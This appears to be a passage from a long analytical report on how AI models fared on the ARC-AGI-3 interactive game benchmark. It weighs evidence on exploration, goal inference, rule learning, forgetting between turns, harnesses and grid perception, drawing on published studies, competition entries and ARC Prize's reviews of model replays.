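Stored knowledge can suggest what a game might be about, but the player still has to choose which moves to try and decide what counts as winning. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, several commentators said this was where the models were weakest. In a launch-day interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Mike Knoop split an AI agent's work into two halves. The first is reading a situation, applying a strategy the system already knows and carrying out the plan, and the second is exploring, building a world model, setting its own goals and coming up with a new strategy. Knoop thought recent models had improved at the first half, but that exploring and finding a strategy remained a major bottleneck, even in Pokémon, which people have written about extensively.

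The *ARC-AGI-3* report also attributes the models' failures to weak exploration, poor revision of hypotheses and inefficient planning under uncertainty. A news commentary, *ARC-AGI-3 Shows AI Models Fail at General Reasoning* (2026), cites weaknesses in exploration, goal inference and adaptive planning. Both lists closely follow the abilities the designers set out to test, so the low scores alone can't confirm that these weaknesses caused the failures.

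In an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, instead emphasized that developers had trained the models heavily for coding. He also said that a model would often misidentify the game as something like Battleships or Pac-Man and be unable to abandon that interpretation. On this account, the model has a goal, but it comes from the wrong game.

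### What it costs to test an idea

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), players use actions either to explore and learn the rules or to carry out a strategy once they have one. Both kinds of action count equally towards the score. Suppose someone who knows the game can finish a level in 10 moves, and the human baseline is 20. A model that uses 30 moves to experiment and then plays perfectly has taken 40, so it scores 25% for the level.

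The human baseline comes from people who were new to the game, so it includes some exploration. A model can therefore guess wrong at first and still get full marks, as long as it learns about as much from each experiment as a person does.

The game gives players very little help in working out its goal. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, point out that finishing a level is the only reward, and that the games they studied had no more than ten levels each. The level simply continues whether a player is pursuing the wrong goal or making slow progress towards the right one. Each new level also adds mechanics, so even finishing one doesn't confirm everything the player will need for the next.

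A game with four arrow keys offers four moves each turn, while a game with clicking offers 4,096, one for each cell. The player can't try every cell, so they have to guess which shapes are worth clicking. *Workspace Optimization* adds that a model has no recordings of earlier play to learn from and can't try several moves in parallel to see which is best.

Random play is unlikely to help. To check this, the designers used software to map the states a player could reach in a level and the legal actions linking them, then worked out how often random moves would win. Their limit was 1 in 10,000. Random moves would win the first level of ls20 about 1 time in 355, roughly 28 times the limit, which the designers tolerate in a tutorial. Even if all 55 semi-private games had a first level this easy to win by chance, a random player with one attempt at each would have only about a one in seven chance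 of winning any of them. Such luck can't explain even the 0.50% that Opus 4.6 scored at launch.

### The 2025 preview competition

Random play had gone much further in the preview, a 30-day competition that ARC Prize ran from July to August 2025 with three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and three hidden ones. ARC Prize received 12 entries and tested eight of them on the hidden games. The leading entries were search programs in which no language model chose the moves.

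The winner was StochasticGoose, which Dries Smit developed at the research company Tufa Labs. It used a small neural network that learned during play to predict from the frame which actions would change it. In vc33, the program made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned which parts of the screen responded, and then concentrated on those.

Blind Squirrel, by Will Dick, came second. It built a graph of the game states it had visited and discarded actions that changed nothing or led back in a loop. After it won a level, it worked backwards through the graph to label each state with its distance from the win, then trained a small network to favour moves that reduced that distance.

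ARC Prize's results for six of the entries look like this:

| Entry | Method | Levels won | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learned which actions change the frame | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph of states, with rules for pruning | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Graph of frames | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
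| Fluxonian | Language model writing code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play plus a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |

ARC Prize ranked the entries by levels won, but the order changes if they are ranked by score, which measured efficiency against preliminary human data. Fluxonian won far fewer levels than Blind Squirrel but scored higher because it used far fewer actions. StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions per level won, and Fluxonian about 2,400. Neither came close to human efficiency, but the preview results don't support the simple conclusion that search programs explored well and language models explored badly.

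ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to beat with random search and promised to make later ones more resistant to it.

### A program that explores without a goal

The entry called "Explore It Till You Solve It" shows how far a player can get with no idea of what it is trying to achieve. Rudakov, its developer, later described it with Shock and Cowley. It needs no training, and it works as follows:

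1. The program divides the frame into patches of a single colour. It hides anything that looks like a status bar, since otherwise a ticking move counter would make every frame look new.
2. It gives the remaining picture a short code, which lets it recognise a state it has visited before.
3. In games with clicking, it sorts the patches into five groups by size, shape and colour, so that the ones most likely to be buttons come first.
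4. It picks an untried action at random from the first group, performs it and records which state comes next.
5. When the current state has no untried actions left in that group, the program takes the shortest known route to a state that does. If it can't reach one, it adds the next group and carries on.

For instance, if clicking a grey border does nothing, the program records that and never clicks it again in the same state. The method depends on the games being deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result.

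Over full eight-hour runs, the program won a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six preview games. In the official competition, a bug reduced its result to 12 hidden levels instead of the usual 16. When an action restarted the level, the program failed to record that it had tried that action, so it sometimes repeated it in a loop.

Rudakov and colleagues compared their graph program with Fluxonian, the best language-model entry, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fluxonian took only about 4,000 actions per game because it had to wait for the model, so the researchers limited their program to the same number. On the hidden games, the graph program won 10 levels, purely random play won 6, and Fluxonian won 5.

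The researchers took this as a sign that language models struggle to form and test hypotheses systematically. The evidence for that is thin, because Fluxonian's result comes from a single run and a difference of one level from random play could easily be noise. GPT-4.1 was also a much older model than the four ARC Prize tested in March 2026.

The comparison is better evidence for the value of keeping records. A player with a record of what it has tried and what happened can avoid repeating useless moves. People do much of this from memory, and a program can do it perfectly. A language model that can't look back at its earlier moves may fail to do it, however curious or intelligent it is.

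We learn much less about understanding from this method. The graph program never infers a level's goal and wins only when one of its moves happens to produce a winning state. By the third level of ls20 and the sixth of ft09, there were too many possible states to search. A person who understands that the key must match the goal can ignore nearly all of them. Under the launch cut-off of five times the human median, the program would probably run out of moves on many levels long before it won.

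Tufa Labs itself switched to language models. Its successor to StochasticGoose, The Duck, uses a small language model that writes code, and it won a milestone prize in the 2026 competition that ran to the end of June. ARC Prize explains that the second-placed entry, Reki, also relies on a language model but keeps some of the old search rules. When exploring, it favours clicking on small shapes in rare colours, and it stops clicking on a type of object that never responds. In December, Faisal reported that Tufa Labs had won the whole ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

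### Poor exploration or the wrong goal?

Exploration and goal inference can fail separately, and in some replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, exploration went well. In cd82, the game about dipping a container in paint, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip it. But ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 never worked out that it should use the two keys to copy the pattern in the top left corner.

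The same model went wrong in a similar way in cn04. By move 23, it had found that it could rotate a shape and put it in place, which was the right idea. It then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which wasn't the goal. By move 60, with no real signal of progress to go by, it was mistaking changes along the top of the screen for progress.

There are also clear cases of poor exploration. Aioanei and colleagues studied how their small Qwen model played the second level of cn04. In all six successful attempts, the model clicked on another piece within nine actions. In one failed attempt, it pressed a single key, wrongly concluded that only one piece could move, and never clicked, although one more experiment would have revealed the mistake.

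Their comparison of people and the model in ls20 shows a less obvious problem. On the first level, the player has to step on a white plus, which turns the key until it matches the goal. In one recording, a person matched the key and then stepped on the plus again, which undid the match but gave them another look at what the plus does. In one of the model's runs, the screen flashed when the key matched, and the model took this to mean it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal, which opened.

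The model's incorrect theory and the correct one both predicted that the goal would open, so walking there couldn't show which was right. The model corrected itself only several turns later.

Aioanei and colleagues call the person's behaviour "momentum in inquiry", meaning that a player keeps investigating something unexplained even when they could already finish the level. They found that 9 of 18 human players turned the key a second time before entering the goal, while the model did so in one of four runs. They suggest that people may have a drive to understand, but say the recordings can't establish anyone's motive.

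The difference is probably less important than it looks. Half of the human players went to the goal without a second test. In another set of recordings, five of the six people who finished the game turned the key only once on the first level. The scoring also rewards going straight to the goal, since an extra experiment uses moves and may not help until a later level.

Studies of other tasks suggest that language models tend to explore too little. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) found that insufficient exploration limited agents more than poor recall of what they had seen. It attributes the lack of exploration to developers optimising agents to complete a given task in as few steps as possible. Agents optimised this way would be at a disadvantage in a game where the task is unknown.

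*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes agents that notice something useful and don't look into it. In a set of command-line tasks, the researchers left a file containing the solution in the agent's working folder. Agents completed about 56% of the tasks on the first attempt with ordinary instructions, and about 82% when the instructions told them to find and run the file. In a different test environment, one agent listed "solution" among the available commands and moved on without checking what it did. The researchers call this a lack of curiosity. An agent might also leave such a file alone because using it looks like cheating, so the result may overstate the problem.

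### Do models play better when they get advice?

If the models failed because they explored poorly or didn't know the goal, giving them the missing information should help. In the DiG-bench experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro won nearly every game once it had a written description of the rules and the win condition. Because the description included both, the result can't show how much of the improvement came from knowing the goal.

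Aioanei and colleagues tested advice more directly, in a harness that let their Qwen model write code. They chose five moments when the model had misread or overlooked evidence it already had. They then had it answer again with no help, with five sentences of advice to check its evidence, or with a note stating the fact it had missed. They counted how often its next step matched what a successful run had done at that point.

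The model could use a fact when a note supplied it, but general advice to check didn't lead it to find one itself. In the game r11l, 15 of 16 replies agreed with the successful run when the model had the note. Only 3 of 16 agreed when it had the advice, fewer than the 7 or 8 of 16 with no help. Across all five situations, the totals were 54 of 80 with the note and 18 of 80 with the advice.

Better individual steps didn't lead to better results over whole games. The researchers combined such notes with experimental actions and other aids, then ran each of the 25 public games 39 times with this combination and 39 times without it. The average score was 19.19 with it and 18.84 without, a difference well within the margin of error.

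Training the model to check its ideas made it play worse. The researchers rewrote 736 of its replies to include checks and trained it on them. Afterwards, when it wrote a rule as code, it checked the rule against the game record 82% of the time, up from 18%. But on 30 games it hadn't trained on, it completed 55 levels, down from 141. Its replies were more than three times as long, but it still had 48 minutes per game. Every training example contained a check, so the model had no chance to learn when a check wasn't worth making. The researchers caution that other behaviour changed as well, so the checking may not have caused the drop.

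The prompt in this harness already told the model that, when unsure, it should try "a discriminating probe", meaning an action whose result would separate one theory from another. But in a sample of 50 failed attempts, the model fully tested its theory before relying on it in only 11, partly tested it in 25, and didn't test it in 14. These counts are rough, because a second reading of 32 of the attempts found a test in 21 of them, while the first reading had found one in only 8.

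Chance also affects whether a model completes a level. The researchers took four failed attempts, restored the game and the conversation at a chosen point in each, and let the model continue ten times from there. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations with no help. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model can't explore, because the model may just have happened to try the wrong thing.

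These results come from one small model, and larger ones may respond better to advice. There is also reason to doubt that GPT-5.5 was simply unable to explore. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 15 of the 25 public games, with an average score of 58.12%, when it could write a program simulating each game and test plans in it. The paper suggests better exploration prompts, a list of competing hypotheses, and actions chosen to disprove the current theory, but only as future improvements. The same model scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's own setup, though on the harder semi-private games, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, GPT-5.5 could evidently work out the goals of most public games when it had better support.

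### The dispute over the bare prompt

ARC Prize told the models to win but didn't tell them that the rules were hidden, that the game had several levels or that experimenting might help. Critics argued that the models failed partly because nobody had told them what kind of task it was.

Chollet's answer depends on what "general" means in artificial general intelligence. According to The Decoder, he said that a general system can solve any new task by itself, which is different from having trained for a wide range of tasks. In his view, either general intelligence is possible for AI, and such a system will eventually solve the games because ordinary people can, or AI is an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task.

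Kamradt gave Push to Talk a more practical reason. ARC Prize had to draw a line somewhere, and it chose the interface through which the public uses a model. Anything the developer builds behind that interface counts as part of the model because it has to serve many purposes, while a clever prompt that someone adds in front of it doesn't count.

The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a test of a harness built by Duke University researchers who had seen only the three games from the preview. With the harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but it stayed at 0.0% on bp35. Neither game was among those three, so the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. ARC Prize's conclusion that such engineering doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games is therefore too strong.

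Chollet's argument is a good reason to keep the prompt short in a test of general intelligence, but it doesn't show whether a sentence or two of advice would have helped the models of March 2026.

The human testers also had more chance to learn what kind of task they were facing. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, they had no task-specific instructions but got through about nine games in an average session. After the first one or two, they would have known that the games have hidden rules, start easy and add something new at each level, whereas a model began every game with only the prompt.

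Later results show that the short prompt was enough for a more capable model. Six months after the launch, ARC Prize published a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness. Lukas Donkers, the first developer hired to make the games, had told Push to Talk in the spring that he didn't see AI learning a truly new game as it played, and that only a completely new kind of system would master the benchmark.

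## Turning observations into rules and carrying them to the next level

Exploring a game gives the player a list of facts, such as which key turns an object and which click does nothing. To win, the player has to combine those facts into rules that still work on later levels, where the layout changes and new mechanics appear. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the models of spring 2026 failed most often at this step. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* cites the findings as a reason to have models write down their rules in a form they can test, but notes that ARC Prize didn't check whether this would help.

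### How ARC Prize read the replays

ARC Prize published its review on 1 May 2026, five weeks after the benchmark's launch. The 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 amount to about three runs per public game for each model.

ARC Prize first wrote a winning strategy for each game. It then had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with that strategy and identify where the models went wrong. ARC Prize combined the results across games for each model, then across the two models, and a person checked the conclusions. Opus 4.7's reasoning came from the normal test, and GPT-5.5's came from its separate run in "analysis mode".

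Besides the false analogies to known games, ARC Prize reported two patterns. Models identified what an action did but not the rule behind it, and they won levels without learning the game. ARC Prize called the failure to find the rule the "most dominant pattern" but gave no counts for any of the three.

### Noticing an effect but missing the rule

ARC Prize's main example is Opus 4.7's run on cd82. The model quickly learned how to turn the container and dip it in paint, but it still had to work out that the container's orientation decides which side gets the paint, so it should turn the container before dipping it.

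That conclusion takes more than putting two observations together. The player has to dip, turn the container, dip again and compare the results to see that orientation matters. It also has to recognise the pattern in the top left corner as something to copy. A model could fail because it didn't know the orientation rule or because it didn't know the goal. ARC Prize's category covers both, so the cd82 case doesn't show which was the obstacle.

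In cn04, the player has to fit shapes together so that their coloured endpoints meet. Opus 4.7 worked out how to rotate and place the shapes but tried to make them overlap instead of joining their endpoints. According to ARC Prize, the model had also formed a theory involving a timer, a progress bar and some kind of conversion, and spent the start of the game clicking around based on that theory.

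People found cn04 confusing too. Liu and colleagues recorded one participant who was unsure how the red endpoints should meet and reported understanding this only after completing the level. Another believed that a shape had to enter a second shape before its length could change, but later found that clicking the shape's white endpoint was enough and withdrew the earlier explanation.

Some runs failed even earlier. ARC Prize reported in June that in the game dc22, Opus 4.7 took 295 actions and reset 17 times without ever identifying which object it was controlling. That left it with hardly any correct observations to turn into rules. Its successor, Opus 4.8, inferred by frame 30 that switches connected the parts of the maze.

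### Winning a level for the wrong reason

In ka59, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions but wrongly treated a click as a way to teleport the character it was controlling. The level has two characters and two targets, and a click probably switched control from one character to the other. This could easily look like a teleport to a player who expected one, because the active character would seem to jump to the clicked spot.

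The second level requires the player to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 instead adapted its theory into "click each target to fill it", and ARC Prize says the run never recovered. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* explains that the model took its win as confirmation of the teleport theory.

But the win couldn't confirm the theory if the correct rule would have produced the same result. Clicking an empty cell might have been a better test, because a teleport should move the character there, while a click that only switches characters should do nothing. The model had little reason to try this on the first level, because its theory seemed to be working.

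Other researchers have seen the same mistake. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes an early version of the agent that won the first level of wa30 on a theory of "pushable boxes" and then failed the second by relying on it again. In one cd82 attempt that Aioanei and colleagues studied, their small Qwen model had a table of how paint would pour in each direction. It wrote that completing level 3 had validated the table, although the winning plan never poured to the left.

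ARC Prize also puts Opus 4.7's run on ar25 in this category, but it fits less well because the model won the first level with a correct rule, not through luck that hid a false theory. In ar25, one object moves as the mirror image of another. By ARC Prize's account, the model understood this by step 4 and won the first level. The second level adds a mirror line that the player can move. The model discovered this at step 227, but it didn't use the discovery and instead invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip.

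A month later, ARC Prize gave a different account of how Opus 4.7 had played ar25. It said the model had won the first level by brute force in 136 actions and "never verbalized the rule", whereas Opus 4.8 had stated the rule by frame 5, including the mirror line's column. The two accounts may describe different runs. If they describe the same one, the later account better fits an action count more than four times the human baseline, though the model may also have understood the mirroring early and taken a long time to work out how to use it.

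### Sticking with a wrong theory or dropping a right one

ARC Prize found that the two models failed in different ways when compressing many observations into a short rule. Opus 4.7 formed a wrong rule and was confident in it, while GPT-5.5 had trouble forming a rule at all.

Opus 4.7 discovered mechanics and carried out short plans more quickly, but it was also more likely to adopt a false rule and act on it aggressively. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, so it was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to turn it into a plan. In ka59, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but never committed to that interpretation, and it did much the same with the mirror effect in ar25.

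GPT-5.5's comment about Breakout in ls20 also sounds undecided. The passage quoted by The Decoder begins "Then again, it could be more like 'Breakout'", which is how a model would list options. This fits ARC Prize's description of indecision better than the idea that a single false analogy had taken over, although The Decoder says the assumption ruled out any progress.

The contrast is plausible, but ARC Prize didn't compare the models under the same conditions. The analysis mode encouraged GPT-5.5 to explain its thinking, which probably made it mention more ideas and so raised the chance that one of them was right. Some of GPT-5.5's apparent breadth and indecision may therefore come from the mode.

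We also can't tell from the scores which habit is worse, because the gap between 0.43% and 0.18% equals only about three first-level wins at human pace, if each game has six levels.

People also form incomplete theories, which are often enough. Liu and colleagues found loose descriptions of a mechanic in half the completed human runs, compared with 14.3% of completed runs by AI systems with elaborate harnesses. In tu93, one participant said an enemy followed the player's path, without specifying how far behind, and planned to lure it into a detour. One AI system instead listed the five row coordinates on a patrolling enemy's route and worked out that a round trip took eight moves.

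People don't turn effects into rules especially quickly either. In the cases the researchers could date, people first showed they had recognised a mechanic an average of 90.8 actions after it first took effect, compared with 24.4 for the AI systems with harnesses. People don't say everything they have understood, so the true gap may be smaller. The AI systems also used newer models than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so those earlier models may not have learned as quickly. Still, the result shows that a player can start slowly and finish the game.

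### How much the replays can prove

ARC Prize's review covers only the easier public games and only two models, both of which nearly always failed. Without successful runs for comparison, it's hard to know which of their mistakes mattered.

Even in the successful runs that Liu and colleagues studied, the AI systems never visibly corrected about a quarter of their false conclusions, and people never visibly corrected 4 of their 15. A player can finish a game while believing something false about it, so finding a false belief in a failed run doesn't prove that the belief caused the failure.

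The coding agents knew the winning strategy when they labelled the reasoning, so they may have mistaken a passing remark for the moment when the model found the right idea. The human check should have removed some errors, but ARC Prize didn't report how many cases people checked or how often they disagreed with the agents.

Aioanei and colleagues used a similar method and did measure agreement. Their readers were also AI agents, with written instructions and each game's source code. The researchers had 32 failed attempts read a second time, and the two readings matched on the main cause in only 16. They matched in 17 on whether the model had tested its rule before relying on it, a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

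AI labelling seems to work better for narrower questions. Liu and colleagues asked a model to find when a player first recognised a particular mechanic. They checked 100 of its answers and judged 97 correct. The reason a whole run failed is much more open to interpretation.

A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its moves. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) treats this reasoning as evidence of behaviour, not as a faithful record of internal computation, and notes that some providers show only a summary of the hidden reasoning. The paper examined 80 correct answers to problems above the models' measured capacity. In 30 of them, the visible reasoning did not include the enumeration needed to reach the answer.

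Traces from the games can also leave out rules that the model knows. Liu and colleagues found evidence that GPT-6 Astra had recognised 77.5% of the mechanics it encountered in the Standard harness, where it finished 12 of the 25 public games. In the Provider Adapter harness, where the preserved reasoning stays hidden from outsiders, they found such evidence for only 41.2%. Yet the model finished all 25 games, so it must have understood more than it wrote down. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 may likewise have known rules that don't appear in their traces.

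### What other studies found in failed and successful runs

The most direct check on ARC Prize's findings comes from a model that ARC Prize didn't review. Aioanei and colleagues selected 109 attempts in which their Qwen model got stuck on a level, almost always one that it had completed in another attempt. The readers gave each attempt one main cause:

| Main cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Wrong theory of the level | 38 |
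| Run ended or was paused with a plan available | 20 |
| Misread the board or its own output | 13 |
| Found the right idea and abandoned it | 13 |
| Measured something inexactly in code | 9 |
| Acted on a rule without checking it | 8 |
| Problem with the harness | 8 |

Wrong theories are the largest group, which supports ARC Prize's general picture. If we include contributing causes, a wrong theory played a part in 75 attempts, and abandoning a correct idea played a part in 30. One model showed both habits that ARC Prize used to distinguish Opus 4.7 from GPT-5.5.

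The study also found that a model can abandon a good rule because of a slip, which ARC Prize's categories don't capture. In cn04, the Qwen model wrote a program to search for arrangements in which all the pieces fitted together. It left out the offset of one piece, found no solutions and concluded that fitting the pieces together couldn't be the goal. With the offset restored, the search finds four solutions. The model rejected the right idea because of a measurement error, but a short summary would make this look like a failure to commit to the idea.

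Such slips were common. Aioanei and colleagues also compared pairs of attempts on eight levels where one attempt cost far more than the other. In six of the eight, the model in the more costly attempt found a useful rule and then misread evidence in its own output.

In a subset of 50 stuck attempts, the model carried on in 32 despite evidence against its theory. In 15, it treated an important feature as decoration, an animation or part of the display. But it also stated a new rule after a failure in 31 of the 50, so it could sometimes revise its ideas.

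Wu and colleagues looked more closely at what a model carries from one level to the next. Their agent could keep only what it wrote in files, while the harness logged every action and frame. They examined 689 transitions between levels across seven runs with three models.

When the agent moves to a new level, it has to separate the rules of the game from facts about the level it has just finished. In the game su15, for example, the agent wrote a program simulating level 5. For level 6, it kept five functions that described the game's rules and replaced four that described details such as the pieces on the board and the condition for winning.

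In m0r0, the agent carried over a detail that changed between levels. The player has to bring two markers together using mirrored controls, and the direction that worked on level 4 was reversed on level 5 and again on level 6. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent assumed on level 5 that the old direction still applied. In two of them, it then rewrote its program so that it had to set the direction on each level, and it found the right one on level 6 within a few actions. In the third, it only changed the direction to suit level 5, and was wrong again on level 6.

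The belief was true when the agent formed it, so the agent could discover the error only by trying the belief on the new level, not by checking it against the record of level 4. Wu and colleagues consider this kind of outdated belief the most damaging error they found. Even so, the three runs scored between 96.87% and 99.95% on the public games. The agent noticed the error and recovered, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do on the second level of ka59.

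*Kepler* (2026) describes a system that checks a solution before replaying it in the scored attempt. Two frontier models using this system scored 100 in 43 of 50 games. The system reliably carried out a correct solution program once it had one. The difficult cases were those in which it never discovered a mechanic it needed, which is closer to a failure of exploration than a failure to build rules from good observations. But these are the few games that defeated strong models with a lot of support, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 may have failed on nearly everything for a different reason.

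### Forgetting can look like a failure to learn

Both of the patterns ARC Prize described could also arise if a model forgot what it had worked out. Suppose a model playing cd82 in the Standard harness reasons privately that it should turn the container and then dip it, but replies with only the name of the key that turns it. On the next turn, it can see which key it pressed and what happened, but its private reasoning is gone, including the plan. To an outside reader, the model would seem to have noticed an effect but failed to build a rule from it. OpenAI later saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol and blamed much of it on the harness.

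For the same reason, a model can learn a rule on one level and lose it by a later one. On level 4 of re86, the Qwen model that Aioanei and colleagues studied correctly stated that passing over a coloured square changes a shape's colour. By level 7, the harness had cut the older parts of the conversation, and the model described the goal as "color-agnostic". Losing a rule in this way was the main cause in six of the 109 stuck attempts.

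The effect seems to have been larger for GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness. Liu and colleagues counted how often a model recognised a mechanic and later lost or changed its understanding of it. This happened with 55 of 221 mechanics (25%) in the Standard harness and 4 of 132 (3%) in the Provider Adapter, but they warn that the rates are hard to compare because the two setups reveal different amounts of reasoning. Astra still dropped rules it had already recognised, although it is far stronger than GPT-5.5.

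Forgetting is a less obvious explanation for Opus 4.7's run on ka59, because the model remembered a false theory and kept using it across two levels. But notes can preserve a conclusion without the doubts that came with it. The early agent that Wu and colleagues built stored its knowledge as written summaries. It guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, filed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as fact from then on.

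GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 might have differed partly because they carried different information forward between turns. If Opus 4.7 wrote more of its theory into its replies, it would tend to look stubborn, while a model that left its theory out would have to start again each turn and would look indecisive. The official setup may also not have suited both developers' models equally well. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* interprets later comments by Chollet as conceding that the setup had put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. Nobody has published a test of whether this explains the contrast between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

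Opus 4.7 did far better on the public games when a harness gave it the full log and let it write code. It completed 116 of the 183 levels and scored 46.82%, Wu and colleagues report. It still failed to finish about a third of the levels, but it could evidently learn rules and use them on later ones. Because the harness provided both the log and the ability to write code, the result can't show which of the two the model had been missing.

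## Whether the models could read the grid

A player can't learn the rule that governs an object it hasn't noticed. ARC Prize sent the launch models each frame as text, so they may have failed because they couldn't pick out the objects. If so, some of what looks like poor rule learning in the replays could have started with poor perception. Banwait (2026) makes the strongest claim in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, that perception matters more than planning throughout the benchmark.

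At launch, the ARC Prize Foundation ruled out difficulty reading the grid as the reason the models failed. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, the foundation made the games turn-based to test reasoning rather than perception, and it concluded from an early experiment that neither perception nor the input format was limiting the models.

### A frame as text

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens. OpenAI says its models take in ARC Prize's grids at one token per cell, so a frame takes up roughly 4,000 tokens. The cells are listed row by row in a single sequence, which keeps horizontal neighbors together but puts vertical neighbors 64 places apart.

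In one of Banwait's logged runs of ls20, the first key press moved the player's piece, a square of 25 cells, up by its own height. This changed 50 cells on the board and two more in a gauge. A person sees a square move, but in the text the 50 changed numbers form ten groups of five, with 59 other numbers between each group and the next. The model has to find them by comparing two lists of 4,096 numbers, then recognise that the same block has reappeared 320 places earlier. If the piece had moved right instead, the block would have reappeared five places later.

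Shapes are harder still. In ls20, the player has to judge whether the key in the corner matches the figure in the goal. On the opening frame, the key is twice as tall and twice as wide as the goal's figure, so it covers 24 cells while the figure covers six. The two also have different orientations. To compare them, a model has to work out both outlines from numbers in several rows.

None of this makes the text unreadable, since it contains every cell of the grid. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly treated the older ARC puzzles as a text task too, and models did well on them. But those grids were probably familiar from training, and they have at most 900 cells.

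### What the Duke harness changed

That experiment tested the Duke University harness, which raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on tr87 but left it at 0.0% on bp35. Because the model could win tr87 through the existing text interface, ARC Prize concluded that perception and format weren't limiting performance.

The conclusion about perception doesn't follow, because the harness changed how the model could read the grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the harness as the Read-Grep-Bash Agent, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, and describes it as a coding agent that searches the game logs and runs Python scripts over them. Instead of spotting 50 changed numbers by reading, a model with these tools can use a few lines of Python to compare two frames, group touching cells of the same colour into objects and print how far each one moved.

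The tr87 result therefore shows that the text contained enough information, and that Opus 4.6 could reason through the game once it had code to read the frames. It doesn't settle whether the model could read them unaided, as the official test required, because the logs also gave it a complete record of its past moves, which may have mattered more than any help reading the frames.

The failure on bp35 is just as hard to interpret, because Opus 4.6 may have misread the game despite the tools, or read it correctly and failed to work out the rules. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the later model Claude Opus 5 completed every level without screenshots, so the game can be won from text frames.

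ARC Prize also concluded that such harnesses don't transfer to new games. Both tr87 and bp35 were new to the harness, but The Decoder's launch article called tr87 a "known" environment and bp35 an unfamiliar one, which made the conclusion more persuasive.

The harness's overall result also counts against the conclusion. It scored 50.2% across the 25 public games on the leaderboard. Even if it scored 100% on the three games it was built on, it must have averaged at least about 43% on the other 22. The score is self-reported, the researchers may have submitted a later version than the one ARC Prize tested, and the hidden games are harder. But a harness that averages 43% on games its builders hadn't seen has generalized reasonably well.

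### Signs that the models could see

The replays support ARC Prize's position better than the Duke experiment does. Working from text, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often correctly described what a key had just done, which they could hardly have done if they couldn't make sense of the grid. ARC Prize later wrote that Opus 4.8 read the games "as objects & systems, not pictures", one level of abstraction above Opus 4.7. Both Opus models received the same input format, so the improvement came from the model.

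However, noticing a change is easier than taking in a whole scene. When a key turns a container, the changed numbers at least show the model where to look, but nothing marks out a target pattern that stays the same from frame to frame. Opus 4.7 never used the target pattern in cd82, and the replay doesn't show whether it overlooked the pattern or saw it and didn't understand its purpose. Its failure to identify the object it controlled in dc22 looks more like a perception problem.

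Aioanei and colleagues come closest to counting how often misreading was the problem. When their Qwen model got stuck, the main reason was a wrong theory of the level about three times as often as it was a misreading of the board or of the model's own output. The model could use code to inspect the frames, so reading errors were probably more common among models that couldn't.

### Replacing the text with images

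Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, ran a more direct test by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same 25 public games as both text and images. VISTA is a harness that shows the model images, stores every frame and lets the model look back at earlier ones. The researchers built up to it in stages, starting with ARC Prize's setup and replacing the text frames with images of 512 by 512 pixels.

OpenAI's experiment with memory settings supplies a text score to set beside one of the intermediate stages:

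| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Text frames | Image frames |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's setup | 13.33% | 47.32% |
| With retained reasoning or a continuous conversation, plus compaction | 38.3% | 65.82% |
| Full VISTA harness | About the same as images | 99.00% |

The rise from 13.33% to 47.32% is larger than the one OpenAI got from its memory settings. But Han and colleagues ran the model through Codex, while the official score came from OpenAI's developer interface, so they treat the official score only as an outside reference. Codex normally retains earlier reasoning, so part of the gain may have come from that rather than from images.

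Images also use far fewer tokens than text, at about 308 per frame compared with roughly 4,000. An action can return up to seven frames, so a history limited to 175,000 tokens would hold about six such actions as text or about 80 as images. Han and colleagues suspect that this saving contributed to the higher score. The model may have played better partly because it had access to more of its history, rather than because it saw the objects more clearly.

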